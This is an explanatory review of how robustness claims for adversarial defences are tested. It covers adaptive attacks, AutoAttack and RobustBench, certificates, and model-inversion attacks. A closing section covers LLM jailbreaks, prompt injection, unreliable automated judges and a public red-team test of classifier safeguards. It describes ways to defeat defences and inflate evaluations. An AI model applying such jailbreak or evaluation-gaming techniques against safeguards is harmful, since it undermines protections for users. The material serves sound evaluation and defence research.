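A sensible rule is that the published robustness figure stops applying after the first change that affects the model's answers, and the amended version needs a new one. A limit on the number of changes would be more arbitrary. To apply the rule, someone can run both versions on the same clean and altered images, with the same random numbers if the defence uses any. If all the scores match, the change probably didn't affect the answers, as when code is only made faster. If they differ, the robustness may still be the same, but only a new evaluation can show that.

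Authors could also name one version of a defence as final before inviting outsiders to attack it. Readers don't have to abandon an idea because one version of it failed, but they have good reason to doubt a fourth version after three have failed.

### How much computation is enough

The attack on a diffusion purifier described earlier could process only 16 images a day on a data-centre processor. Few academic groups have enough computing power to run it on a full test set. If reviewers insist on attacks like this, they may shut smaller groups out of the field, and authors with one graphics card can fairly object that they can't meet the demand.

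Carlini and colleagues think defence authors should run attacks until more steps no longer help, because a threat model must not restrict how an attacker searches. They note that attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries. Cryptographers can reasonably assume limits on an attacker's computing power because breaking a modern cipher would take an astronomical amount of computation, but defences against adversarial examples often make an attack only ten or a hundred times slower.

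The two sides also measure an attack's running time differently. An evaluator has to attack hundreds or thousands of images to estimate accuracy, while a real attacker may need only one. At 16 images a day, one image takes an hour and a half, and many attackers could wait that long.

This suggests that evaluators can save computation by running a full-strength attack on fewer images. At that speed, attacking 100 images takes just over six days, and the result has a sampling margin of up to 10 points either way. That is too imprecise to confirm a two-point improvement, but precise enough to show that a claim of 70% robust accuracy is wrong if the attack leaves 30%. Running a weaker attack on all 10,000 images would reduce the margin to 1 point but could overstate robustness by 40 points. The smaller sample is preferable because an evaluator can calculate the sampling error, whereas the overstatement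 would go unnoticed.

An attack also takes human time, though this may be less than authors fear. In a screen recording, Carlini attacks a detection defence. He starts writing an ordinary PGD attack after 26 minutes, matches the results in the defence's paper after 44, and starts work on a stronger attack after 59. By 72 minutes, the detector's AUC is 0.40, which is worse than random guessing. This is only one defence and Carlini is unusually experienced, so other people should expect to need longer. But even a few days would be short compared with the months that authors often spend building a defence.

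The two sides could settle a dispute about computation by agreeing on a random sample of images and letting the attacker keep adding steps and restarts. The original evaluation stopped too early if accuracy continues to fall. If accuracy levels off, the defence's authors have a stronger case, although this also happens when an attack follows a useless gradient.

### Whether tiny changes matter

Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can rotate it, crop it or add a border, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Critics of this kind of limit, called a max-norm budget, argue that researchers have spent years on a constraint that real attackers don't face. Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call such threat models "highly limited" and cite a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues on the mismatch with real threats. They also question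 the popular example of an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a road sign, because few people would have a financial motive to do so.

Robustness to small changes may also fail to carry over to other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained only on max-norm adversarial examples gains limited robustness to attacks constrained in a different way. Carlini thinks the whole field is in a "mid-life crisis". He argues that between 2013 and 2016 researchers chose problems that looked manageable but turned out to be very hard. Now that machine learning is widely used, researchers also have to solve the harder problems of real systems.

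Carlini and colleagues reply that a model that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. This is true if the realistic attacker can make all the small changes as well as larger ones. For example, someone who uploads a picture to a filter controls every pixel. If they also know the model's weights, they can do everything the max-norm attacker can, so a model that fails against the max-norm attacker will also fail against them.

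Other attackers have less control over the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't choose the value of each pixel the camera records, and a malware author can't change a byte if doing so makes the program crash. For these attackers, the reply from Carlini and colleagues is only a prediction. It may well be right, but they give no experiment to support it.

Researchers could test this prediction on one real task by asking people to attack a dozen models, with very different accuracies at 8/255, using the means available to a real attacker. If some models that fail at 8/255 withstand these attacks, the prediction is wrong for that task. The experiment would also show whether the models that do best at 8/255 do best against these attacks. That matters more to anyone choosing a defence, and the reply from Carlini and colleagues doesn't cover it.

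Some reasons for measuring robustness are unrelated to attackers. Networks now match or beat people on many tasks, yet changes that a person would ignore can reduce the networks' accuracy to random guessing. Carlini and colleagues therefore also treat robustness as a measure of how far machines are from human abilities, although some adversarial examples appear to fool people who have only a short time to look. For this purpose, a well-defined limit on the changes is more useful than a realistic one. But when authors justify a defence on security grounds, Carlini and colleagues say that its threat model should realistically describe some attacker. The critics' objection is therefore fair when a paper uses the threat of criminals to justify a defence but tests it only against small pixel changes.

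### Incentives

Carlini describes a researcher who has spent six months building a defence. If they try hard to break it and succeed, they have a negative result they can't publish, whereas if they stop sooner, they may have a paper. He doesn't think authors set out to do a bad evaluation, but strong attacks take time to develop, and it is hard to find that time when nobody demands them and a successful one would ruin the paper.

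Reviewers often can't make up for this. In early 2020, Carlini estimated that each of the three main machine-learning conferences had recently received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences. If each paper had three reviewers, and each reviewer had an even chance of knowing how to evaluate a defence, about 6 to 12 papers per conference would have had no reviewer who knew how. The even chance is only an assumption, but Carlini also expects a few broken defences to get through review by luck.

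He also thinks reviewers favour papers that claim very high accuracy under every threat model, and reject more modest ones. This would let many mistaken papers into conferences even if most evaluations were sound. Suppose authors submit 100 defences, of which 5 are real advances and 95 add nothing. If a fifth of those 95 have a faulty evaluation that makes them look excellent, 19 worthless defences will look as good as the 5 real advances. Reviewers who accept all 24 will be wrong 79% of the time, although only 19% of the submitted papers had a faulty evaluation.

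Carlini's account is one attacker's impression, and he gives no figures on rejected papers. His proposal that conferences accept papers with small improvements under narrow threat models is still sensible, because it would give authors less reason to claim more than they could test.

### Corrections

Shan and colleagues could add Carlini's attacks to the honeypot paper because it wasn't yet final. Once a paper appears in the proceedings, its authors have no routine opportunity to correct it. Reliable counts of how many authors have retracted or amended broken defence papers are hard to find.

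Carlini and colleagues write that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, new papers should compare their results with the 80%. Otherwise an improvement to 85% looks like a step backwards, and researchers are under pressure to report an even higher number. Carlini and colleagues also say that many defences build on earlier work that later attacks have completely broken.

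A public list called robust-ml shows the claims of white-box defences alongside other people's analyses, which the original papers don't include. Its entry for defensive distillation, for example, gives the original claim that attacks on MNIST succeeded only 0.45% of the time, although Carlini and Wagner broke that defence in 2016. The list includes only defences and analyses that have public code and that someone has submitted.

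### The same error in privacy research

Researchers who study model inversion attacks have recently found similar mistakes in their own field. In these attacks, the attacker has a trained face classifier and tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. The attacker starts with a face from an image generator and follows the classifier's gradient to adjust it until the classifier identifies it as the target. Researchers then use a separate classifier to check whether the result looks like the right person.

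Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that evaluators often test defences against this threat with a fixed attack, even when the defence interferes with the gradients the attack needs. They made two simple changes to the standard attack, using a different loss function and steps ten times as large. On one dataset of faces, the share of reconstructions that the separate classifier recognised rose as follows:

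| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |

High figures are bad for privacy. They are also lower bounds, because a better attack might recover more faces.

NegLS looked best under the standard attack because it suppresses the gradients that this attack follows. Smith and colleagues tried two replacements for the attack's loss function. The first was cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers. If p is the probability that the model gives to the target person, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that person's logit is p − 1, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. The standard attack uses Poincaré loss to avoid this problem. The second replacement was a modified cross-entropy whose gradient is about p − 1.05, so the attack can keep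 improving the face even when the model is almost certain.

Some of the defences still helped under the strongest attack. Compared with the undefended model, TL-DMI reduced recognition by 67 points under the standard attack and by 51 under the strongest one, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 points. The benefit of NegLS fell from 72 points to 28, and that of Trap-MID from 42 to 10. Smith and colleagues used the same few changes on every model, so an attack designed for a specific defence might reduce its benefit further.

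The choice of judge also affected the results. For one adversarially trained model, the usual judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct. People would have to compare the reconstructions with photographs of the real faces to determine which judge is more accurate.

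## Can standard attacks or proofs settle a robustness claim?

Many disputes over broken defences are about whether the authors attacked their own defence hard enough. Researchers have tried to settle this with standard attacks and with proofs. If every author ran the same strong attack with the same settings, nobody could get a better robustness figure by choosing a weak attack. A proof would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

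### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because evaluators kept choosing poor settings for PGD, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. It runs four attacks:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual loss function.
2. APGD-DLR adjusts its steps in the same way but uses a different loss, and it aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
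3. FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the image into another class, also trying nine labels.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The first two attacks start with steps twice as large as the budget and shorten them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, they check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image so far. At a budget of 8/255, the steps begin at 16/255, and four halvings bring them down to 1/255.

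The second attack's loss deals with the very large logits that made defensive distillation look robust. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(logit of the right class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the right class has a logit of 200 and the next two have 0 and −50, the loss is −200/250 = −0.8. Dividing every logit by 40 gives 5, 0 and −1.25, and the loss is −5/6.25, which is still −0.8. Scaling up the logits therefore doesn't change this loss.

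AutoAttack gives each gradient-based run 100 steps and Square Attack 5,000 queries, whatever the model or dataset. This makes results from different papers easier to compare, because they all come from the same search and evaluators can't choose a bad step size. But the search can still work better against one model than another. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

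### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, using the original weights where they could get them. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the published figure on 48 of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points on 13 of them and by more than 30 on 8. On the remaining model, the original evaluation used a PGD variant with 180 restarts and gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its results list one.)

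The drop was less than four points for about half of the models in the main table. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so sampling error may explain some of the smaller drops, but it can't explain drops of 30 points. The re-test leaves out defences whose authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so it doesn't show how often published figures are wrong in general.

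Three of the models show why AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack:

| Model | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

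On the first model, replacing cross-entropy with the other loss and targeting particular labels reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 0%. On the second, FAB left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as the model's clean accuracy. Across all 49 models, APGD-DLR was the most dependable single attack, never finishing more than 12 percentage points behind the best one. Each of the other three fell at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

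### Which defences the leaderboard admits

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack, and they accept only defences on which they expect it to work. A model must:

- have gradients that are not zero in general, which rules out defences that round their inputs
- give the same answer every time it sees the same image
- classify an image without running an optimisation loop.

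Authors must also describe the defence in a public paper and share the trained model. The leaderboard's maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model based on its authors' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified.

These rules exclude many of the defences in earlier sections. Thermometer encoding has zero gradients, DiffPure is random, and Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop for every image. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions can bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if somebody develops a reliable standard test for the excluded types. They argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The earlier cases mostly support this argument, but a model's absence from the leaderboard isn't evidence that it is weak.

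### The leading CIFAR-10 result

The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the 2024 model, with 73.71% robust accuracy. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, which is also 73.71%, so no attack the maintainers have recorded has done better than AutoAttack on this model. This is good evidence for the figure because anyone may submit a stronger result, but the page doesn't show how many people have tried.

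The second entry shows that an adaptive attack can find failures that AutoAttack misses. MeanSparse adds a component to the leading model that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. AutoAttack left 75.28% accuracy, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. But the component's output is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero. When evaluators ran the two APGD attacks with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the model without MeanSparse.

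The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse seemed to raise accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but BPDA brought it down to 42.25%. An error of two or three points is small compared with the failures in the 2020 re-test, but it was larger than the claimed improvement. Authors who add a component to a leading model therefore need to test it with an attack designed for that component, even if the model meets the admission rules.

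### Where AutoAttack stops short

The k-Winners-Take-All defence also has non-zero gradients, no randomness and no loop, so the rules admit it. Its published accuracy under attack was much higher than the true figure, and AutoAttack found only part of the error:

| Evaluation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.5% |
| The same with Square Attack run 30 times instead of once | 7.4% |
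| Adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 0% |

Croce and colleagues found that Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, although it uses less information about the model. They saw this as a warning sign, so they made AutoAttack automatically flag any case where Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks. At the time of their paper, k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry that had been flagged.

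The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where the others fail. If a defence defeats both kinds of attack, AutoAttack detects no difference between them and reports a high accuracy without a warning.

### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues say that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they broke. Two reviewers of their paper objected that AutoAttack was a counterexample, since it had recently broken many defences without any adjustment.

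They replied that AutoAttack had done less well than their own attacks on k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net and at least two other defences. They added that it couldn't be applied to many of the 13 defences. Five were detectors, for which the hard part is finding a loss function that covers both the detector and the classifier. Another was a speech-to-text system, and one limited the number of pixels an attacker may change.

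The third point described how to build a worthless defence that passes AutoAttack. Someone could take a model on which FAB and Square Attack happen to fail, then add a rounding step that gives AutoAttack's two versions of PGD a gradient of zero. All four attacks would fail, although BPDA would easily bypass the rounding. RobustBench's first rule would keep this model off the leaderboard, but an author could still publish it with an excellent AutoAttack score.

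According to the reply, most of the models in the AutoAttack study used adversarial training. This changes a network's weights but not the steps it takes to classify an image, so an attacker usually has nothing to adapt to. AutoAttack's good record on such models is therefore weak evidence of how well it tests purifiers or detectors.

These points show that one fixed set of attacks is not enough. They don't rule out a program that could choose or write a suitable attack for each defence. AI agents have already done this for some defences, though they failed on most of the defences in real research code.

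AutoAttack's designers agree with most of this. In RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues call AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary to each other". They argue that evaluators can mostly do without adaptive attacks if they accept only certain kinds of model, but they still invite outsiders to submit adaptive results. Both sides would therefore trust AutoAttack on an ordinary adversarially trained network but would not rely on it for a new purifier.

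### Measuring how good an attack is

AutoAttack's result doesn't show how much lower accuracy might go. AttackBench, a benchmark published in 2025, estimates this by comparing each attack with a pool of others. The attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image. AttackBench takes the smallest change that any attack in the pool finds for each image and uses these to plot the "attack frontier", the lowest curve of accuracy against budget that the pool can produce.

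An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes found by the whole pool are 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps. The frontier reaches zero accuracy at 8 steps, and the area under it equals the average of the four numbers, which is 5. If one attack finds changes of 2, 6, 6 and 8, the area under its curve is 5.5. Its score is

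(8 − 5.5) / (8 − 5) = 0.83.

A score of 1 would mean that no other attack in the pool did better on any image.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to build combinations of attacks. Its program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack, or the longer run of an attack, that improves the average score most per query (one forward or backward pass through the model). It stops at a limit the evaluator sets, such as 4,000 or 12,000 queries per image. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's four as building blocks, but for a single budget at a time.

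Scionis and colleagues built their combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 10 of the 13 for max-norm changes and on 12 for Euclidean ones. But at the usual max-norm budget alone, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 and did 0.2 points worse on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any of those models. The new method therefore doesn't yet improve on AutoAttack for the standard CIFAR-10 claim at 8/255, but one run of it covers every budget.

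Model rankings can change with the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at different Euclidean budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. The evidence is weaker for max-norm changes, where they found only one pair of models whose order reversed at some budget above the usual one.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, since further queries could only lower its curve. This shows which model would rank higher after 12,000 queries, but it doesn't prove their claim that the new model is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve even further.

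The score is also unreliable for the defences people argue about most, those that mask their gradients. Against such a defence, every attack in the pool can score close to 1 on a frontier that is far too high. Scionis and colleagues say their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and does not faithfully evaluate these defences.

### How a proof works

A certificate avoids the question of which attacks to try by proving that no permitted change to an input can alter the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier sees only two pixels, a and b, and answers "7" whenever 2a − b is positive. An image has a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The attacker's best move is to lower a to 0.5 and raise b to 0.6, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is still positive, so the answer stays "7" under every permitted change.

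A program can compute lower and upper bounds for every number in a deep network, layer by layer. The resulting ranges always contain every value that can occur, but they are often too wide. For example, if a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and a later layer subtracts one copy of a from another, the result is always 0, but a program that treats the copies as independent gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, until the program can no longer rule out a wrong answer that the network would never give.

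Each test image is therefore either certified by the program, successfully attacked, or left undecided. The MNIST network with a proven minimum accuracy, mentioned earlier, has only 64 undecided images out of 10,000. Its developers trained it to be easy to certify, and it was also the most resistant to attack of the MNIST models Croce and Hein tested. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially when certification was not part of the training, and they leave these lower bounds off their leaderboard.

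### Randomized smoothing

Tracking ranges becomes impractical for very large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed a method that doesn't look inside the network at all in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and answers with the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

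R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof shows that, of all classifiers that give the top label to 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a flat plane as its boundary. The plane must be 0.64 from the image for 90% of the copies to fall on the top label's side. If the attacker moves the image 0.34 towards the plane, about 73% of the copies still get the top label, which loses its majority only when the image reaches the plane.

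The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the defender accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 and the radius is about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 1.9. The number of copies limits the radius even when they all agree, and each further increase takes many more copies.

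A Euclidean radius of 0.64 does not cover a max-norm budget of 0.031, or 8/255, even though 0.64 is the larger number. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the radius covers changes of only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255, to each number. To cover every change within 8/255, the radius would have to be 1.74, and with the same noise the top label would need a probability of about 99.97%.

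### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to a given image, but not that the answer is right or that it will survive larger changes. Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein exploited both limits in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020) by making large but smooth changes to images, mostly to brightness and colour, that a person would hardly notice. The defended models misclassified the altered images and certified those wrong answers with large radii.

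An image and an altered copy can have different labels and each have a certified radius of 0.64, but only if the Euclidean distance between them is at least 1.28. If they were closer, the two guarantees would contradict each other. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore had to go well outside the radius. Adding 0.05 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter, but the Euclidean size of this change is 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.8, more than four times the radius.

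Despite the paper's title, this isn't a break in the sense used here, because the changes are outside the threat model. It does refute a natural reading of the certificate, that a large radius means the model's answer can be trusted. Someone who receives an image from a stranger can't use the certificate to tell whether it is an original or an altered copy.

Other attacks target the program that produces the certificate. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, adding 1 to 100 million gives exactly 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used similar rounding errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They found images that a network misclassified even though a verification program had declared it robust there. These attacks work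 when the image is very close to the limit of what the program can certify, where a tiny error can change the result.

| What goes wrong | What it refutes |
|---|---|
| A model misclassifies an image changed by more than the certified radius | The reader's interpretation |
| A wrong answer comes with a large radius | The reader's interpretation |
| Rounding makes the program certify an image it shouldn't | The code |
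| An unlucky sample gives too high an estimate of p | Nothing, if it happens no more often than stated |
| A model with exact arithmetic changes its answer within a correctly computed radius | The theorem |

Ghiasi and colleagues' attack belongs in the first two rows and Jia and Rinard's in the third. Neither attack produced anything for the last row. A developer can fix the problem in the third row by rounding every intermediate result in the cautious direction, which makes the certified radius slightly smaller. Changing the code would not help with the first two rows, because the program already does what its developers claimed.

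### The price of a proof

The gap between proven and measured accuracy is much wider on harder datasets than on MNIST. For CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255, Bohang Zhang and colleagues certified about 40% of test images in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), while the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 73.71%. Later certified results may be somewhat higher. Certified models at this budget also tend to have much lower clean accuracy than the leading RobustBench model, which reaches 93.68%.

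The two figures come from different models, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. A better attack could lower the 73.71% figure, but no attack within the budget can lower the 40% figure if the code is correct. If the leading model's true robust accuracy is above 40%, as its record suggests, a defender who insists on a proof accepts a less robust model in order to know how robust it is.

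## Do the same disputes arise over language models?

A language model writes free text instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, so its defences must prevent different failures. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them.

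Disputes about weak tests also arise over language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that none of the 12 published defences they tested was robust to adaptive attacks, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. People also argue about whether an attack on a language model succeeded at all, which is seldom in doubt when a classifier labels a cat as a dog.

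### Why there is no agreed budget

Researchers limit pixel changes so that an image's original label stays correct, a purpose that doesn't apply to jailbreaks (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. But weapon instructions are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. Researchers studying jailbreaks therefore usually let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model.

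Without a limit on the attacker's inputs, researchers can't make a claim like "70% at 8/255", and they have no bounded set of inputs to cover with a proof. For this reason, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences. Yet some limit seems necessary, because a user who gets a model to repeat harmful text they supplied has gained nothing.

Searching for attacks on language models is also harder. Text changes in whole words or parts of words, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly along a gradient as PGD adjusts pixels. Rando and colleagues write that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run against a classifier with informative gradients.

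It is also harder to measure how much usefulness a defence removes from a language model. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, much like a classifier that always answers "cat". The classifier's failure is easy to detect by measuring its accuracy on clean inputs, but people use language models for so many tasks that no single test can measure the whole loss.

### Automated judges

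Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response didn't begin with a stock refusal, so even a rambling or useless answer counted as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing evaluation methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgement. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

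Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the responses. If α is the true success rate, the rate they should expect to measure is

measured rate = (share of harmful responses flagged) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. The error rates below follow from the other figures in their example:

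| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy gives no warning of the 14-point gap.

False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. If 1% of responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, the measured rate of harmful responses is about 5.9%. Only about 15% of the flagged responses are harmful.

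Measured accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for image classifiers, but it may not be for language models, because the judge can count errors that never happened and the model may then be more robust than measured. The judge can also be too lenient. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters responses with a model similar to the judge, the judge will tend to miss whatever the filter misses, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score.

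### Two tests of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that automated judges do only slightly better than chance when assessing responses from attacked models. The study tested four models with 100 harmful requests and five attacks, one of which was to make the request directly. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, a widely used judge called HarmBench was right 45% to 58% of the time on answers to direct requests, depending on the model.

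Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got a much better result from the same judge. On 400 responses that people had already labelled, HarmBench's verdicts matched the labels 88.3% of the time. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, had the highest agreement of the six judges, at 92.3%. JADES flagged 5.8% of the responses that people considered failures.

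The two studies tested the judges on very different responses. In "A Coin Flip for Safety", people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. For example, a judge that correctly identifies 900 obvious refusals but gets only 55 of 100 difficult responses right would be 95.5% accurate on the full set and 55% accurate on the difficult ones. The coin-flip comparison is therefore misleading about how judges do on all responses.

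It is still a serious warning about reported successes, all of which are flagged responses. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. The paper gives the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but it also describes ratings becoming rarer as they rise from 1 to 5, which supports the counts.

High accuracy can hide this problem, as Mu's second dataset shows. People judged 73 of its 330 responses to be successful attacks, and none of the 330 was an outright refusal. A judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged as successful attacks were. JADES did best on this dataset too, which matters because its developers had created the first one. Both datasets are in English and use older models, so the figures may not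 apply to current models.

"A Coin Flip for Safety" suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. A reported success rate of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In one of the paper's comparisons, this moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. The correction ignores successes that the judge missed, and it requires measuring precision on the same model and attack. Combining several judges' votes isn't a reliable alternative, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

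### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so retries help an attacker, as they do against randomised image defences. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Papers can report different success rates for the same attack on the same language model. An attack may succeed in 5% of attempts but on 40% of requests, because a request counts as a success if any attempt at it works. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison that gave one attack a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

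Nobody can convert one rate into the other from the average alone, because some requests may be much easier than others. Both models in this example have a 20% success rate per attempt over 100 requests:

| Model's behaviour | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 20 requests and always refuses 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Answers every request 20% of the time | 20% | 89% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Llama 2 chat models under many output settings. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied widely.

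They also sent one of these models 160 plain requests, 50 times each, and measured at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But authors who allow many attempts need to show that their attack does better than repeating the plain request.

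Repetition also increases a judge's false alarms. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 5.8% of its responses, as JADES did in Mu's first test. If the model answers each request ten times and the errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one response for 45% of the requests. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having people check the flagged responses, or at least by not stopping at the first flagged response.

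### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a success rate for one attempt with one for 392 attempts. Each study must also measure its own quantity accurately, which requires knowing the judge's error rates for each model and attack.

The requests have to be suitable too. In the set of 160, some supposedly harmful requests were ordinary questions, such as how adult websites organise paid subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, clearly comply in two, and be borderline in seven. A high success rate on such requests may only mean that the model is helpful.

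These conditions apply to rates. If a developer claims that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, one confirmed example refutes the claim, without any estimate of how often it happens.

### Anthropic's public test

In February 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model defended by separate classifiers, which checked what users typed and what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the rules and the results. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and the main goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight.

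In an earlier private test with ten questions, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's researchers as saying that participants mostly targeted the evaluation protocol, which appeared to be weaker than the safeguards.

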